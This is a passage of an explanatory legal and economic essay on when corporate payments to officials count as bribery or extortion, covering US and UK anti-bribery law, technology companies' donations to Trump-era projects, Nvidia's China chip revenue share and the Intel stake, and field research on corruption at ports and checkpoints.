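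The Justice Department announced its first case under the Act on 16 November 2026, against Ada Serrano, Honduras's former consul general in Atlanta. A Tennessee company booked consular appointments for Hondurans and drove them to Atlanta, charging each client about $300. According to the indictment, Serrano received part of that fee, let the company book appointments that the consulate would otherwise have refused, and moved its clients ahead of others. Prosecutors put the total above $375,000, according to WSB-TV's *Former Honduran consul general charged in $375K bribery and money laundering scheme* (2026).

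The same facts can make the company look like a victim or a customer. Prosecutors told the press that Serrano "required" the company to collect the cash, but it also received better service than its competitors. Nobody has publicly charged it. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) suggests that charges may still come, the company may have cooperated, or prosecutors may have regarded the payments as facilitating ones. The newer Act has no exception for facilitating payments, so an official could commit a crime by accepting a payment that was not a crime for an American company to make.

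The case was easy to bring because Serrano was in Atlanta. A minister who stays in their own country is much harder to arrest, and a serving head of state has immunity in American courts.

### Enforcement since the 2025 pause

In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the FCPA, citing harm to "American economic competitiveness". Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, ended the pause in June with new guidelines. Miller & Chevalier (2026) list four considerations for prosecutors: eliminating cartels and international criminal groups, protecting fair opportunities for US companies, advancing national security, and concentrating on serious misconduct. Under the guidelines, prosecutors should also not penalise "routine business practices in other nations", according to PubKGroup. Hogan Lovells notes that the guidelines also apply to the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act.

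Prosecutions have continued, but some kinds of enforcement have declined. In February 2026 a jury convicted a former coal executive, Charles Hobson, of bribing Egyptian officials to win contracts. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports two guilty pleas that month over bribes in Latin America. The SEC, however, had brought no new FCPA cases in 2026 by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026).

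The department also asked a court to dismiss charges against Indian businessmen linked to the Adani Group, whom prosecutors had accused in 2024 of a scheme involving $250 million in bribes for solar contracts. It said the alleged conduct had no effect on US companies, did not involve national security and "was not egregious". If the department does not consider a $250 million scheme egregious, the size of the bribes alone will not make a case a priority.

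A company can also experience an FCPA prosecution as political pressure. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) records the first indictment of a corporation under the Act in 15 years. The defendant, SGO, is the parent of the voting machine company Smartmatic. SGO says that prosecutors are punishing it for its role in the 2020 US election and for its defamation suits against Trump's allies. The government replies that in 2018 career prosecutors began investigating alleged bribes in the Philippines, and that they charged the company only after settlement talks failed.

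Companies should not treat current enforcement priorities as permission, because the usual five-year statute of limitations would let prosecutors under the next president bring charges over a payment made in late 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren has introduced a bill to extend the limit to ten years.

### When the American official is the foreign one

Under British law, an American official is a foreign public official. Section 6 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 makes it a crime to give an advantage to such an official, or to someone else at the official's request, intending to influence the official and to gain business or a business advantage. Giving the advantage is not a crime if the written law that applies to the official permits or requires the official to be influenced by it. A law that merely lets the official accept gifts is not enough.

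| | US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act | UK Bribery Act, Section 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers payments to US officials | No | Yes |
| Requires corrupt intent | Yes | No, only intent to influence the official and gain business or an advantage |
| Covers a gift to a third party that the official names | Only if the payer knows that an official will receive some of it | Yes |
| Exempts small facilitating payments | Yes | No |

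Under Section 7, a company that does any part of its business in the UK is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe anywhere in the world to benefit it, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In May 2026 Ultra Electronics agreed to pay about £15 million to settle such a case over public contracts in Algeria and Oman.

A developer with its head office in California and a working office in London could commit a British offence by paying for a favour in Washington, even if no American prosecutor objected. The risk is modest, though. British government guidance accepts that owning a UK subsidiary does not by itself make the parent a UK business. A prosecution also needs the consent of a senior prosecutor, who might be reluctant to accuse a company of bribing an American president. Investigations can also be slow; the one into Ultra took about eight years.

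### Chips, data centres and market access

An AI company first needs to work out who counts as a foreign official. The term covers a customs officer who clears chips abroad and a purchasing manager at a cloud provider that a foreign government controls, but not the American official who signs the chips' export licence. Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, which often come from state companies. A manager at a state electricity company who wants a payment to move a data centre up the queue for a grid connection is probably a foreign official too.

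Bribes in such projects are more likely to pass through an intermediary than to be paid directly in cash. A French bank and a US investment firm paid a Libyan sales agent more than $90 million in commissions, and the agent used some of it to bribe officials. The two companies together paid about $600 million in penalties. It is therefore a warning sign if a minister insists that a developer hire a particular consultant or take the minister's cousin's company as its local partner.

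Suppose an AI developer is still choosing a site when an official demands $5 million for the permit. The Senate report on the Act treats such a payment as a price for market entry, and paying it is a crime. Now suppose the developer has already spent $2 billion on the building when the official refuses to connect the power. Refusing to pay would cause an enormous loss, but the pressure is still economic, and the Justice Department's position is that the developer must not pay. If soldiers threaten to burn the building down with engineers inside, the developer has the same defence as a company that pays to keep its oil rig from being dynamited, which is the Senate report's example of extortion. A threat to burn the building down while it is empty probably also qualifies.

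The 2025 guidelines may make AI projects more likely than many others to attract prosecutors' attention. Pillsbury notes that the guidelines direct prosecutors towards corruption that harms US companies or affects critical infrastructure and US strategic interests, and chips and data centres plausibly count as both. A developer that uses bribes to beat an American rival is a more obvious target than one that displaces only local firms.

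The Act has less to do with what a foreign government wants a model to say. If a ministry requires a company to remove certain answers before launching a chatbot, the ministry benefits as an institution, and nobody receives a bribe unless an individual official also gains something.

### The requests from a foreign official

In request 1, a foreign official withholds a licence that the developer has earned until the developer gives $10 million to the leader's favourite project. If the developer knows that the leader or any other official will pocket some of the money, paying violates the FCPA. The developer could argue that it was only paying for what it was already owed. Scheindlin cited *Alfisi* for the point that juries consider economic coercion when deciding intent, so the argument is not hopeless, but the Resource Guide firmly rejects it. Few people would believe that $10 million was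 a facilitating payment.

The result may change if the project is genuine and no official gains. In a 2010 case that the Resource Guide describes, a foreign agency required the subsidiary of an American non-profit to fund a local microfinance lender as a condition of becoming a bank. The subsidiary proposed to give $1.42 million, vetted the recipient in three stages, barred payments to the recipient's board members and arranged to audit the spending. The department said it would not take action. A developer that took similar care in request 1 might avoid liability under the FCPA, although a court might still find the official's demand unlawful under local law. If the British Act applied, the payment could still be an offence, because the official asked for it and the developer gained an advantage.

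Request 2 is worse for the developer because the developer would be buying a contract. If an official gains personally, this is the clearest kind of FCPA violation. The Resource Guide gives the example of a state electricity employee who offers a company its rivals' confidential bids in exchange for a holiday in Paris. The company that accepts is guilty even though it loses the contract. If the money really goes to a public project, the FCPA may not apply, but the guide lists tying a gift to a contract as a warning sign for charitable payments. Section 6 of the British Act would apply if the developer were within its reach, unless the country's written law allowed the official to be influenced by such a gift.

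Suppose the police in request 4, who want a dissident's conversations, say they will take $50,000 instead. The developer could rely on Opinion 22-1 if its staff faced violence, or if one of them had a medical condition that made jail dangerous. The opinion would help less if healthy employees faced a few nights in an ordinary cell, and the developer, unlike the shipowner, has a business in that country to protect. The SEC's decision not to accuse NATCO of bribery when its staff were threatened with jail is encouraging, but it is not a rule. British guidance is more generous on this point and says that duress is very likely to be available as a defence to people who pay to protect "life, limb or liberty".

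The developer should call its embassy, ask the police for a written legal basis and, if it pays, record exactly what the money was for. Paying might lead the police to demand more money, but it would not hand the dissident over to them.

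## Donations, revenue shares and equity stakes

The officials in the four requests name a price and say what it buys. In most real cases, outsiders see only a payment and a government decision some time before or after it. People tend to explain the payment in one of three ways. Some call it tribute, meaning that the company paid because it feared what officials might otherwise do, which makes it resemble a victim of extortion. Others say the company bought a particular decision, which makes it resemble a briber. Companies usually describe the payment as ordinary politics, since firms give money under most governments because they like the policies or want to be on good terms with whoever is in power. Such giving is mostly legal.

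### Who receives the money

| Recipient | Example | Main legal question |
|---|---|---|
| An official or the official's family | Amazon's $40 million for a film about Melania Trump | Did the company pay a fair price, or did the price hide a gift? |
| A campaign or political committee | $25 million from OpenAI's president and his wife to a pro-Trump committee | Did the politician explicitly promise an official act in return? |
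| A non-profit project that an official favours | Nvidia's $25 million for the White House ballroom | Did the company give in exchange for a specific act, and may the government accept the money? |
| The Treasury | Nvidia's share of its chip sales to China | Does any law let officials charge it? |

Before the 2025 inauguration, Melania Trump pitched a documentary about herself to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, a critical survey by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that Amazon agreed to pay $40 million for it, of which more than 70% was to go to her. The next-highest offer was Disney's, at $14 million. Amazon may simply have overpaid for a film that it expected to attract attention. Its internal forecasts would help settle the question. If Amazon valued the film at $15 million, for example, it was probably paying for something else.

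Trump's lawsuit settlements are also legally payments to a person, because he brought the suits himself, although he directed much of the money to projects. He sued Meta, X and Google for suspending his accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta paid $25 million, including $22 million for a future presidential library. X paid $10 million, and Google's parent company agreed to put $22 million towards the White House ballroom. Platforms regularly defeat suits from suspended users, and a judge had dismissed Trump's case against Twitter, now X, in 2022. The companies therefore probably settled for some reason other than expecting to lose. Their executives' statements to their boards would show whether the companies feared Trump or wanted something from him.

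### The inaugural fund and political committees

An inaugural fund pays for the ceremonies and parties when a president takes office. It can accept unlimited sums from companies but must disclose its larger donors. Trump's 2025 fund raised a record $239 million. Public Citizen counted $35 million of that from technology companies and their executives. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia gave $1 million each. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each gave the same amount.

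Companies also gave to earlier inaugural funds. Trump's first inauguration raised $107 million and Joe Biden's about $62 million, and Microsoft gave $500,000 to each. Giving was therefore normal, but the amounts had grown by 2025. The identical $1 million donations that year count against a purchase, since rivals giving the same amount cannot all be buying an advantage over one another. Each might still have feared being the only one not to give. If a fundraiser had warned a company about not giving, that would be good evidence of tribute.

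The participants described their motives in friendlier terms. Altman said he was "eager to support" Trump's "efforts to ensure America stays ahead". When a reporter asked Trump about the billionaires at his inauguration, he replied, "They're not going to get anything from me."

Much larger sums have gone to super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money as long as they do not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Days before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a startup that Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife later gave MAGA Inc. $25 million. Public Citizen estimates that "Big Tech" has spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans. Elon Musk and Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's parent company, account for $477 million of that, so the total is a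 poor guide to how a typical AI company behaves.

Brockman wrote that it had been "great to see" the administration engage directly with people working on AI. If that was the reason for the gift, it was lawful under the explicit-promise rule in *McCormick*. Other donors hedged by giving to both sides. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz gave $2.5 million to a super PAC backing Trump and then the same amount to one backing his opponent, Kamala Harris.

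Musk's case shows that the timing of a donation can be misleading. In 2025, weeks after he gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., his company xAI announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. But the Pentagon reached an agreement of the same size with Anthropic that July, and Anthropic appears in neither Public Citizen's table of gifts to Trump nor its table of political spending. The more telling evidence is Campaign Legal Center's report that White House staff directed the government's purchasing agency to contract with xAI for its chatbot Grok. Investigators would want to know whether anyone involved in that instruction mentioned Musk's money. The explanation could also be personal loyalty, since Musk had worked for Trump as a senior adviser.

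### The White House ballroom

In July 2025 Trump announced that private donors would pay for a new White House ballroom. He put the cost at $200 million, and later at $400 million. That October the White House named 37 donors but did not disclose the amounts. The sums became public a year later, when the Washington Post obtained a fundraising spreadsheet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia and Apple each gave $25M to Trump's ballroom, Washington Post says*, reports that the spreadsheet listed 67 donations of $10,000 or more, totaling $333 million, of which $77 million came from donors who had asked for anonymity.

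Nvidia and Apple each gave $25 million, the largest amount on the list of donors to Trump's ballroom. Microsoft and Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the military, gave $10 million each, and Amazon and Meta gave $5 million each, according to *Trump's Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked* (Ewall-Wice, 2026). Technology companies and executives together committed more than $126 million, according to *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a summary of the Post's findings by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project.

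Donations for the ballroom pass through the Trust for the National Mall, a charity that supports the parkland around Washington's monuments. *Leaked list shows what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving* (Bishop, 2026) notes that such gifts fall outside campaign finance limits and disclosure rules. This matters most for government contractors, which federal law bars from giving to political committees but not to charities. The Post found that about half of the ballroom money came from companies that held federal contracts during Trump's second term, or from their executives.

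Whether the government may accept the money at all is a separate question. Richard Painter, chief ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, argues that the project violates the intent of the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not provided. If he is right, officials broke the law by building with the money, but that would not make the donors guilty of anything.

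Private money has paid for White House improvements before. Sullivan's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape* describes how first lady Nancy Reagan raised more than $800,000 in the 1980s to refurbish the living quarters. The ballroom donors have given about 400 times as much, or well over 100 times as much after inflation. The White House says the same critics would complain if taxpayers were paying. It can also argue that later presidents will use the building, which makes the benefit look official. But the Tech Oversight Project reports that the money ends up in an account the president controls, and that the pledge form lists Trump's top campaign fundraiser as the main contact.

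### What the companies told Congress

In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Dave Min and nine other Democrats wrote to seven corporate donors, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. All seven had antitrust cases, investigations or mergers that federal officials could influence. The letters asked why the companies had given, whether antitrust had come up in conversations about the gifts, and whether they had donated to the Trust in the previous decade, according to *Democrats question tech giants on Trump ballroom donations, antitrust concerns* (Min's office, 2025). The last question was useful because a company that had supported the Trust for years would have a plausible reason to give that was unconnected with Trump.

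Senator Elizabeth Warren's office's *Warren, Min Release New Details on Trump Ballroom Donations by Giant Corporations* (2026) summarises the replies:

- Microsoft wrote that a fundraiser for the project had approached it about giving.
- Amazon wrote that it had talked with the fundraisers since August 2025 about possible amounts and a dinner for donors.
- Comcast, a cable and media company, wrote that it expected nothing in return.
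- Meta and Nvidia did not address whether there had been a quid pro quo.

Warren's office presented the silence of Meta and Nvidia as a failure to deny a corrupt exchange. Their silence is weak evidence, since lawyers often advise clients to tell hostile questioners as little as possible, and a denial like Comcast's is easy to make. Microsoft's answer shows that it did not volunteer to donate, but charities ask for money all the time. The important questions are whether the fundraiser mentioned the company's business with the government, and whether Microsoft believed that the fundraiser spoke for the president.

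A company can also feel pressure that nobody has expressed. Richard Briffault, a Columbia law professor who once chaired New York City's conflicts of interest board, told Sullivan that firms dependent on contracts or approvals may give because others are giving and they fear falling behind. Those gifts would be tribute, even though no official had made a threat that a prosecutor could charge or a court could stop.

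Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, declined to donate. According to The Washington Times (2026), he worried about appearing to buy favours and said the bank had to "be very careful about how anything is perceived". His decision shows that a large company in a heavily regulated industry could refuse. It is weaker evidence that Nvidia could have refused, because JPMorgan did not need the president's permission to sell its main product in China.

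### Nvidia's gift and the chip decisions

Of these cases, Nvidia's donation brought a request and a pending decision closest together. Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026) reports Huang's sworn testimony that someone from the White House asked for the $25 million in October 2025. Trump was then due to decide whether Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China. Nvidia paid and asked not to be named. On 8 December, Trump approved sales of its H200 chips to selected Chinese customers.

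The Tech Oversight Project instead links the gift to Nvidia's August 2025 deal with Trump over weaker chips. Nvidia gave nearly three months after that deal, which would make the donation a thank-you. Both sequences are accurate, but the timing is weak evidence, because a company that always has something before the president will look suspicious whenever it gives.

Nvidia's request for anonymity is more revealing, though it does not prove a trade. A company seeking a good public reputation would normally want credit for a donation, whereas an anonymous gift still earns goodwill from the officials who know about it. But Nvidia may have wanted to avoid criticism from customers and staff. By December 2025, it was defending the donation openly and said its support for the country was "independent of any business interests".

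Nvidia's ballroom donation looks like a coerced payment if the person who asked for the money mentioned chip exports, and like an attempt to buy export approval if Nvidia raised exports first. Nvidia's explanation is much more believable if Commerce Department officials had already recommended approving the H200 before anyone discussed the ballroom. According to Cameron, Huang repeatedly told lawmakers that he could not recall key details of his dealings with the administration.

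Documents may fill some of the gaps. Democrats take over House committees in January 2027 and will then be able to issue subpoenas. Basu (2026) reported in *Corporate America's Trump trap* that they were preparing many subpoenas for executives who had courted Trump. In November, Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 notices telling recipients to preserve records, some of them about corporate conduct. Stevenson (2026) points out in *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* that such notices do not establish wrongdoing.

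### Matching donors with contracts and dropped cases

Without such documents, critics have relied on comparing lists of donors with records of federal contracts and enforcement. *BALLROOM BILLIONS*, a June 2026 Public Citizen report by Golinger, O'Grady and Claypool, examined 27 corporate donors, 21 from the White House's list and six from news reports. It checked each against the federal spending database and Public Citizen's own tracker of enforcement cases. It found that 19 of the 27 had received $338 billion in federal contracts over five and a half years, that 14 had won new or larger contracts in the previous six months, and that 16 either faced federal enforcement or had a case against them suspended. Golinger concluded that the companies "hope to curry favor" with the administration.

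That may well be true, but the figures would look much the same if it were not. Companies that can afford to give millions to a president's project are mostly very large, and such companies in America tend to sell to the government and face scrutiny from regulators. As Fortune (2026) noted, the $338 billion includes contracts from the Biden years, before the ballroom project existed. Lockheed Martin, the country's biggest arms maker, accounts for $235 billion of it and would have held huge contracts under any president.

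Federal contracts also do little to explain the biggest technology gifts. Nvidia had received only $10.2 million in contracts over the whole period and Apple $1.9 million, so each gave far more than it had earned from the government. They mainly need favourable decisions on export licences, tariffs and antitrust cases, which do not appear in a spending database.

The enforcement count includes both donors whose cases the government dropped, who may have gained something, and donors still in court, who have not. The Justice Department is still suing Apple for allegedly monopolising the smartphone market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, lost its case against Meta in November 2025. Warren's office said the following January that Meta would benefit if the FTC chose not to appeal, but the FTC appealed that month, after Meta had announced its gift. Meta may still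 have expected something for the gift, but it did not get this favour.

A close match between a donation and a government benefit can raise suspicion without proving an exchange. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, anonymously committed $1 million to the White House ballroom the day after Trump praised him at a summit in Japan. Salesforce then made two commitments of $1 million each. Between them, the Army awarded the company a contract worth up to $5.6 billion, for which the Pentagon said it had received one bid. Investigators would need to find out why nobody else bid, for example whether the Army already depended on Salesforce's software, or whether someone had written the requirements so that only Salesforce could meet them.

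To show that gifts lead to better treatment, researchers would have to compare donors with similar companies that did not give, before and after the gifts, as economists who study political connections do. Even a clear difference would not show whether a company gave out of fear or to buy favors, because a company that gives out of fear may also be treated better.

### Nvidia's revenue share

Nvidia's payments on its China sales are much larger than its gift. At the 25% rate, the $2.4 billion of licensed chips it sold in its latest quarter would bring the Treasury roughly $600 million. Since the money goes to the government, the obvious legal question is whether officials had the power to charge it.

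There are good reasons to doubt that the government can legally take a share of chip export revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the main export control statute forbids fees for considering a licence application. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) relays Representative Gregory Meeks's account of an interview with Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel. According to Meeks, Teter had warned that paying the government a share of the proceeds lacked a legal basis, and the administration then devised a 25% tariff. The chips are made in Taiwan, so officials could charge an import duty when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China.

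BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers the demand was unusual but that Nvidia would comply with a properly enacted, industry-wide rule. Huang and Trump had settled the rate between themselves, without input from other companies, whereas a general rule would make the payment look like an ordinary tax.

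Whether Nvidia was coerced into paying or was buying a favour depends on what it could already expect. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) reported that officials stopped sales of its weaker H20 chip in April 2025 and assured the company three months later that it could resume them. News of the 15% share came only in August. For the H20, Nvidia therefore paid for something officials had already promised, although the promise gave it no legal right to a licence. It had no such promise for the H200, so that payment looks more like buying a favour.

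The administration can argue that if these chips are safe enough to sell to China, taxpayers might as well share the profits, and that Chinese buyers who can get American chips have less reason to buy Chinese ones. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected to the earlier 15% deal, arguing that it risked national security to raise revenue. If the sales are dangerous, the payment does not make them safer. The dispute would be easier to judge if the government published its security assessment of the H200 and the date it was completed. An assessment that found the sales safe before the bargaining began would suggest that Trump charged for a decision he could justify anyway, whereas a change of mind after Nvidia offered money would suggest that the money bought the approval.

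The government may collect money from other deals too. Public Citizen cites reports that Oracle and other investors in TikTok's American business are prepared to pay the administration $10 billion for brokering their purchase. As with the chips, officials would need a law that lets them charge the fee.

### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy about 10% of Intel, an American chipmaker that had fallen behind its rivals, for $8.9 billion. About two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in Chinese companies. Intel said the money came from grants the government had already awarded it but not yet paid.

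Intel therefore gave up shares for money it might have received anyway, which supports the tribute reading. But Intel would have had to meet conditions to get the grants, and it may have preferred guaranteed money now. The deal also freed it from having to share profits with the government on earlier funding. It would help to know whether officials said they would withhold the grants unless they received shares, and whether Tan's job came up in the same conversation.

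Governments sometimes buy into companies for ordinary reasons. In 2009, under Barack Obama, the US Treasury took about 61% of the carmaker General Motors as part of the company's rescue from bankruptcy, and later sold the shares. Intel was not bankrupt, but it is one of the few companies that can make advanced chips in the United States, and a government that subsidises it can reasonably want a return for taxpayers.

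The stake also gives other companies a new way to please officials. Nvidia later invested $5 billion in Intel. Public Citizen quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that some executives see helping Intel as "a way to win favor with the Trump administration". Nvidia and Intel also agreed to develop chips together, so the investment may have made commercial sense whoever owned Intel's shares. The best evidence of Nvidia's motive would be any analysis it made of the deal before the government bought its stake.

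Trump has since considered taking a stake in Nvidia. He told the New York Post in December 2026 that he had thought, "maybe I should do it". Semafor reported that White House officials took the idea seriously but that he had not yet raised it with the company. Nvidia is highly profitable and is not waiting for billions of dollars in grants, so an official who asked it for discounted shares would have little to offer in return except decisions on its exports, tariffs and the Justice Department's antitrust investigation.

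## What research on firms under corrupt officials shows

It is hard to say why Nvidia paid, partly because it is a single case. Economists who study corruption have mostly looked at truckers, importers and factory owners, who are numerous enough to compare. The sums in these studies are small and the officials are junior, but the research helps explain why officials ask one firm for more than another. It also separates payments that cost a firm money from payments that save it money, a distinction bribery law often blurs.

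### Coercive and collusive corruption at two ports

South African firms can import goods through Durban or through Maputo, in neighbouring Mozambique. Sequeira and Djankov (2014), in *Corruption and Firm Behavior*, compared the bribes that officials took at the two ports and found two kinds of corruption. In coercive corruption, an official makes a firm pay more than the set price for something it is entitled to. In collusive corruption, the firm and the official share a gain, usually because the firm pays the official to avoid something it owes, such as import duty.

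Importers in Maputo and Durban have to hire clearing agents, who deal with port officials for them. Eight of these agents recorded the bribes on 1,300 randomly chosen shipments. Officials took a bribe on 53% of shipments in Maputo and about a third in Durban. The average bribe in Maputo was almost three times as large as in Durban, and it more than doubled the port costs of a standard container. Most of the money in Maputo went to customs officers, who met the agents face to face and sometimes moved to a new post after only six weeks. In Durban, agents filed customs papers online, so the bribes went mainly to lower-level staff, who could claim that the docks were congested and threaten to move a container to an expensive depot.

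Maputo's customs officers practised both kinds of corruption. Mozambican importers bribed them to avoid duty, often with only 0.2% of the duty owed. The government lost as much revenue as if it had cut its average tariff by five percentage points. South African importers owed Mozambique no duty because their goods were only passing through, but they had to leave a refundable deposit based on Mozambique's tariff for the product. Officers threatened to inflate the deposit unless the importer paid a bribe.

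Many South African firms responded by avoiding Maputo. A firm whose main input fell under a 20% Mozambican tariff was about 13% less likely to use the port than one whose input fell under a 2.5% tariff, although neither firm would pay the tariff. In areas where trucking to Maputo was 57% cheaper, 46% of the firms still went to Durban. For a firm in Nelspruit, which is 171 kilometres from Maputo and 992 from Durban, the longer trip added about $1,000 to the cost of a container, three or four times the average bribe.

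Sequeira and Djankov think firms spent $1,000 to avoid paying $300 because they wanted to avoid uncertainty more than the bribe, though the two researchers accept that they cannot firmly establish this. Bribes in Maputo varied widely, and a firm could not check whether its agent's last-minute request for cash was genuine. Another limitation is that the data came from the agents' own reports. When observers shadowed the agents for part of the study, recorded bribes fell by 15%, which suggests that some deals did not happen in front of a witness. The drop was smaller for bribes that let the importer escape duty, perhaps because officials feel less shame about a deal that benefits both sides.

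### How the economic categories fit the law

Sequeira and Djankov sort payments by their effect on the firm's costs, while a court mostly asks what the payer intended. The two approaches often give the same result, but not always.

| What the payment buys | Economic category | Payer's position under US law |
|---|---|---|
| A licence the firm has already earned | Coercive | Possible *Barash* defence at home; guilty under the FCPA unless the threat is physical |
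| Escape from a tax or fine the firm owes | Collusive | Guilty of bribery |
| Faster routine service | Collusive | Can be bribery at home; may be a legal facilitating payment abroad |
| A contract that a rival might have won | Collusive | Guilty of bribery |

Compared with the economic research, the law is harshest on a firm that pays a foreign official for something it is already entitled to. An American importer that paid a Maputo officer to leave its deposit alone would be a victim in Sequeira and Djankov's terms. It might still be guilty under the FCPA, unless prosecutors accepted that the bribe was a facilitating payment. According to *Extortion*, a page from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, the line between bribery and extortion varies between countries.

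The economic categories still help investigators predict who will talk. A coerced firm has lost money and so has some reason to complain, if only after the official leaves. In a collusive deal, both sides have gained and both are implicated, so neither has a reason to report the other. Someone who lost out, such as a rival bidder, is a more likely source.

### Who pays and how much

*Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (Svensson 2003) uses a survey that asked Ugandan firms how much they paid in bribes. Some firms reported paying nothing, and firms that faced the same rules reported very different sums. Whether a firm paid depended largely on its industry's regulations, since officials can only demand bribes from firms that need something from them. Among the firms that paid, those able to pay more paid more, and those with more of what Svensson calls "refusal power", the ability to say no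 because they have somewhere else to go, paid less.

Suppose a firm earns 100 where it is and could earn 60 elsewhere. An official who can shut it down can extract up to 40, because the firm would do better to leave than to pay more. If it could earn 80 elsewhere, the most it would pay is 20. If either figure changes, the limit is still the difference between them.

| Situation | Earnings if it stays | Earnings elsewhere | Most it would pay |
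|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Better alternative | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Higher profits where it is | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| The official damages its alternative | 100 | 30 | 70 |

These figures are the most an official could get. The actual amount also depends on the official's own alternatives. A customs officer with a hundred other containers to inspect can wait, but a ministry that relies on one supplier's model can't press as hard. If the two sides had equal bargaining power, they might settle on 20, half of the 40.

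A firm would pay up to 40 for a licence that it had already earned or for a favour of the same value that it had no right to, so the amount it would pay doesn't show who is in the wrong. Huang's account of bargaining a 50% demand down to 25% therefore suggests that the China sales were worth a lot to Nvidia, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia was being coerced or was buying a favour.

Svensson relied on firms' own reports, and people's answers to questions about bribes are unreliable. In surveys across 15 African countries, managers who stated bribes as a percentage of sales reported paying 4 to 15 times as much as managers who stated a sum of money. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a firm may be profitable as a result of its bribes. Svensson tried to control for other explanations of the link between profits and bribes, but a survey can rule out only some of them.

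### Watching the payments on the road to Aceh

For *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, Olken and Barron (2009) sent surveyors to ride with Indonesian truck drivers so that they would not have to rely on drivers' memories. On 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh between November 2005 and July 2006, the surveyors saw more than 6,000 illegal payments. Police, soldiers and weigh station staff took most of the money. The payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13% of the trip's cost. Drivers interviewed separately reported more than twice as much in bribes as the surveyors saw.

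At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over about a dollar or less, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 such payments. They didn't have to make threats, because drivers knew that an officer might beat them, delay them or write a ticket that would make them lose several days' work. Payments were about 17% higher when a surveyor could see a gun, and each additional officer added about 5%. Drivers paid less if their truck was more than about 12 years old or carried cheap cargo, which fits Svensson's finding that officials charge by ability to pay.

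A court would find very little in the drivers' case that looked like a demand, but the drivers had seen what happened to people who refused. This is a reason not to give much weight to the absence of a demand when a company under a powerful official makes a gift that nobody seems to have asked for. But without similar evidence that officials punish companies for not giving, the lack of a demand could just as well mean that there was no pressure.

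Both kinds of corruption occurred at the weigh stations. Of the trucks in the study, 84% were more than 5% over the weight limit, and only 3% of those received a ticket. The other drivers paid a bribe that rose by about 36 cents for each extra ton, so they and the officials both gained while the road wore out. But two-thirds of the trucks that were not overweight also had to pay.

During the study, the government was withdrawing more than 31,000 soldiers and police from Aceh under a peace agreement. On the Aceh part of one route, checkpoints fell from about 30 a trip to two or three. Officers on the part in neighbouring North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody, began to charge more. Even on the estimate most favourable to drivers, an 80% cut in checkpoints would reduce the cost of getting through them by only 51%.

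Olken and Barron explain this by treating each checkpoint as a small monopoly. Suppose a driver has to pay a total of *P* and the share of possible trips that go ahead is 1 − *P*, so nobody travels once *P* reaches 1. An official who controlled the whole road would collect the most by setting *P* at 1/2. If *n* officers each set their own price, each ignores the revenue the others lose when a higher price reduces traffic, and the total rises to *n*/(*n* + 1). With four officers, drivers pay 4/5 and only a fifth of the trips go ahead. Together the officers collect 0.16, while a single official would collect 0.25. So a company that needs approval from several corrupt offices may pay more, and get less done, than one that pays a single leader who controls them all.

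The order of the checkpoints mattered too. Suppose two officers can each take half of whatever the trip is still worth. The last officer gets 1/2, but the first gets only 1/4, because the driver will lose half the value at the later checkpoint and only the other half is left to bargain over. The last officer gets more whatever the share. On the route with no large towns along the way, payments rose by about 16% from the start of the trip to the end. There was no clear pattern on the other route, where officers may not have known how far a truck was going.

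The sample was not random, since the researchers rode only with firms that agreed to take part, and special trucks carried some kinds of cargo. The two routes may also have recovered from the 2004 tsunami at different speeds, which could have affected prices. In one of the more encouraging results, which was accidental, the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter about two weeks after the researchers presented early findings to the press in April 2006.

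### Officials who come back for more

Courts won't enforce a bribery agreement, so the official can break it or ask for another bribe for the same service, as Svensson (2005) points out in *Eight Questions about Corruption*. He contrasts this with successful lobbying to remove a licence requirement, which helps the whole industry and tends to last because reversing the change takes effort. Bribing an official to ignore the requirement mostly helps the firm that pays, and it may have to pay again next year.

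The problem gets worse once a firm has made an investment that it can't take back. Suppose a developer could earn 100 by building a data centre in one country and 80 by building it elsewhere. Before it builds, an official can get at most 20 from it. After it builds, it might earn only 30 by leaving, because it can move the chips but not the building or the power connection, so the official can now get up to 70.

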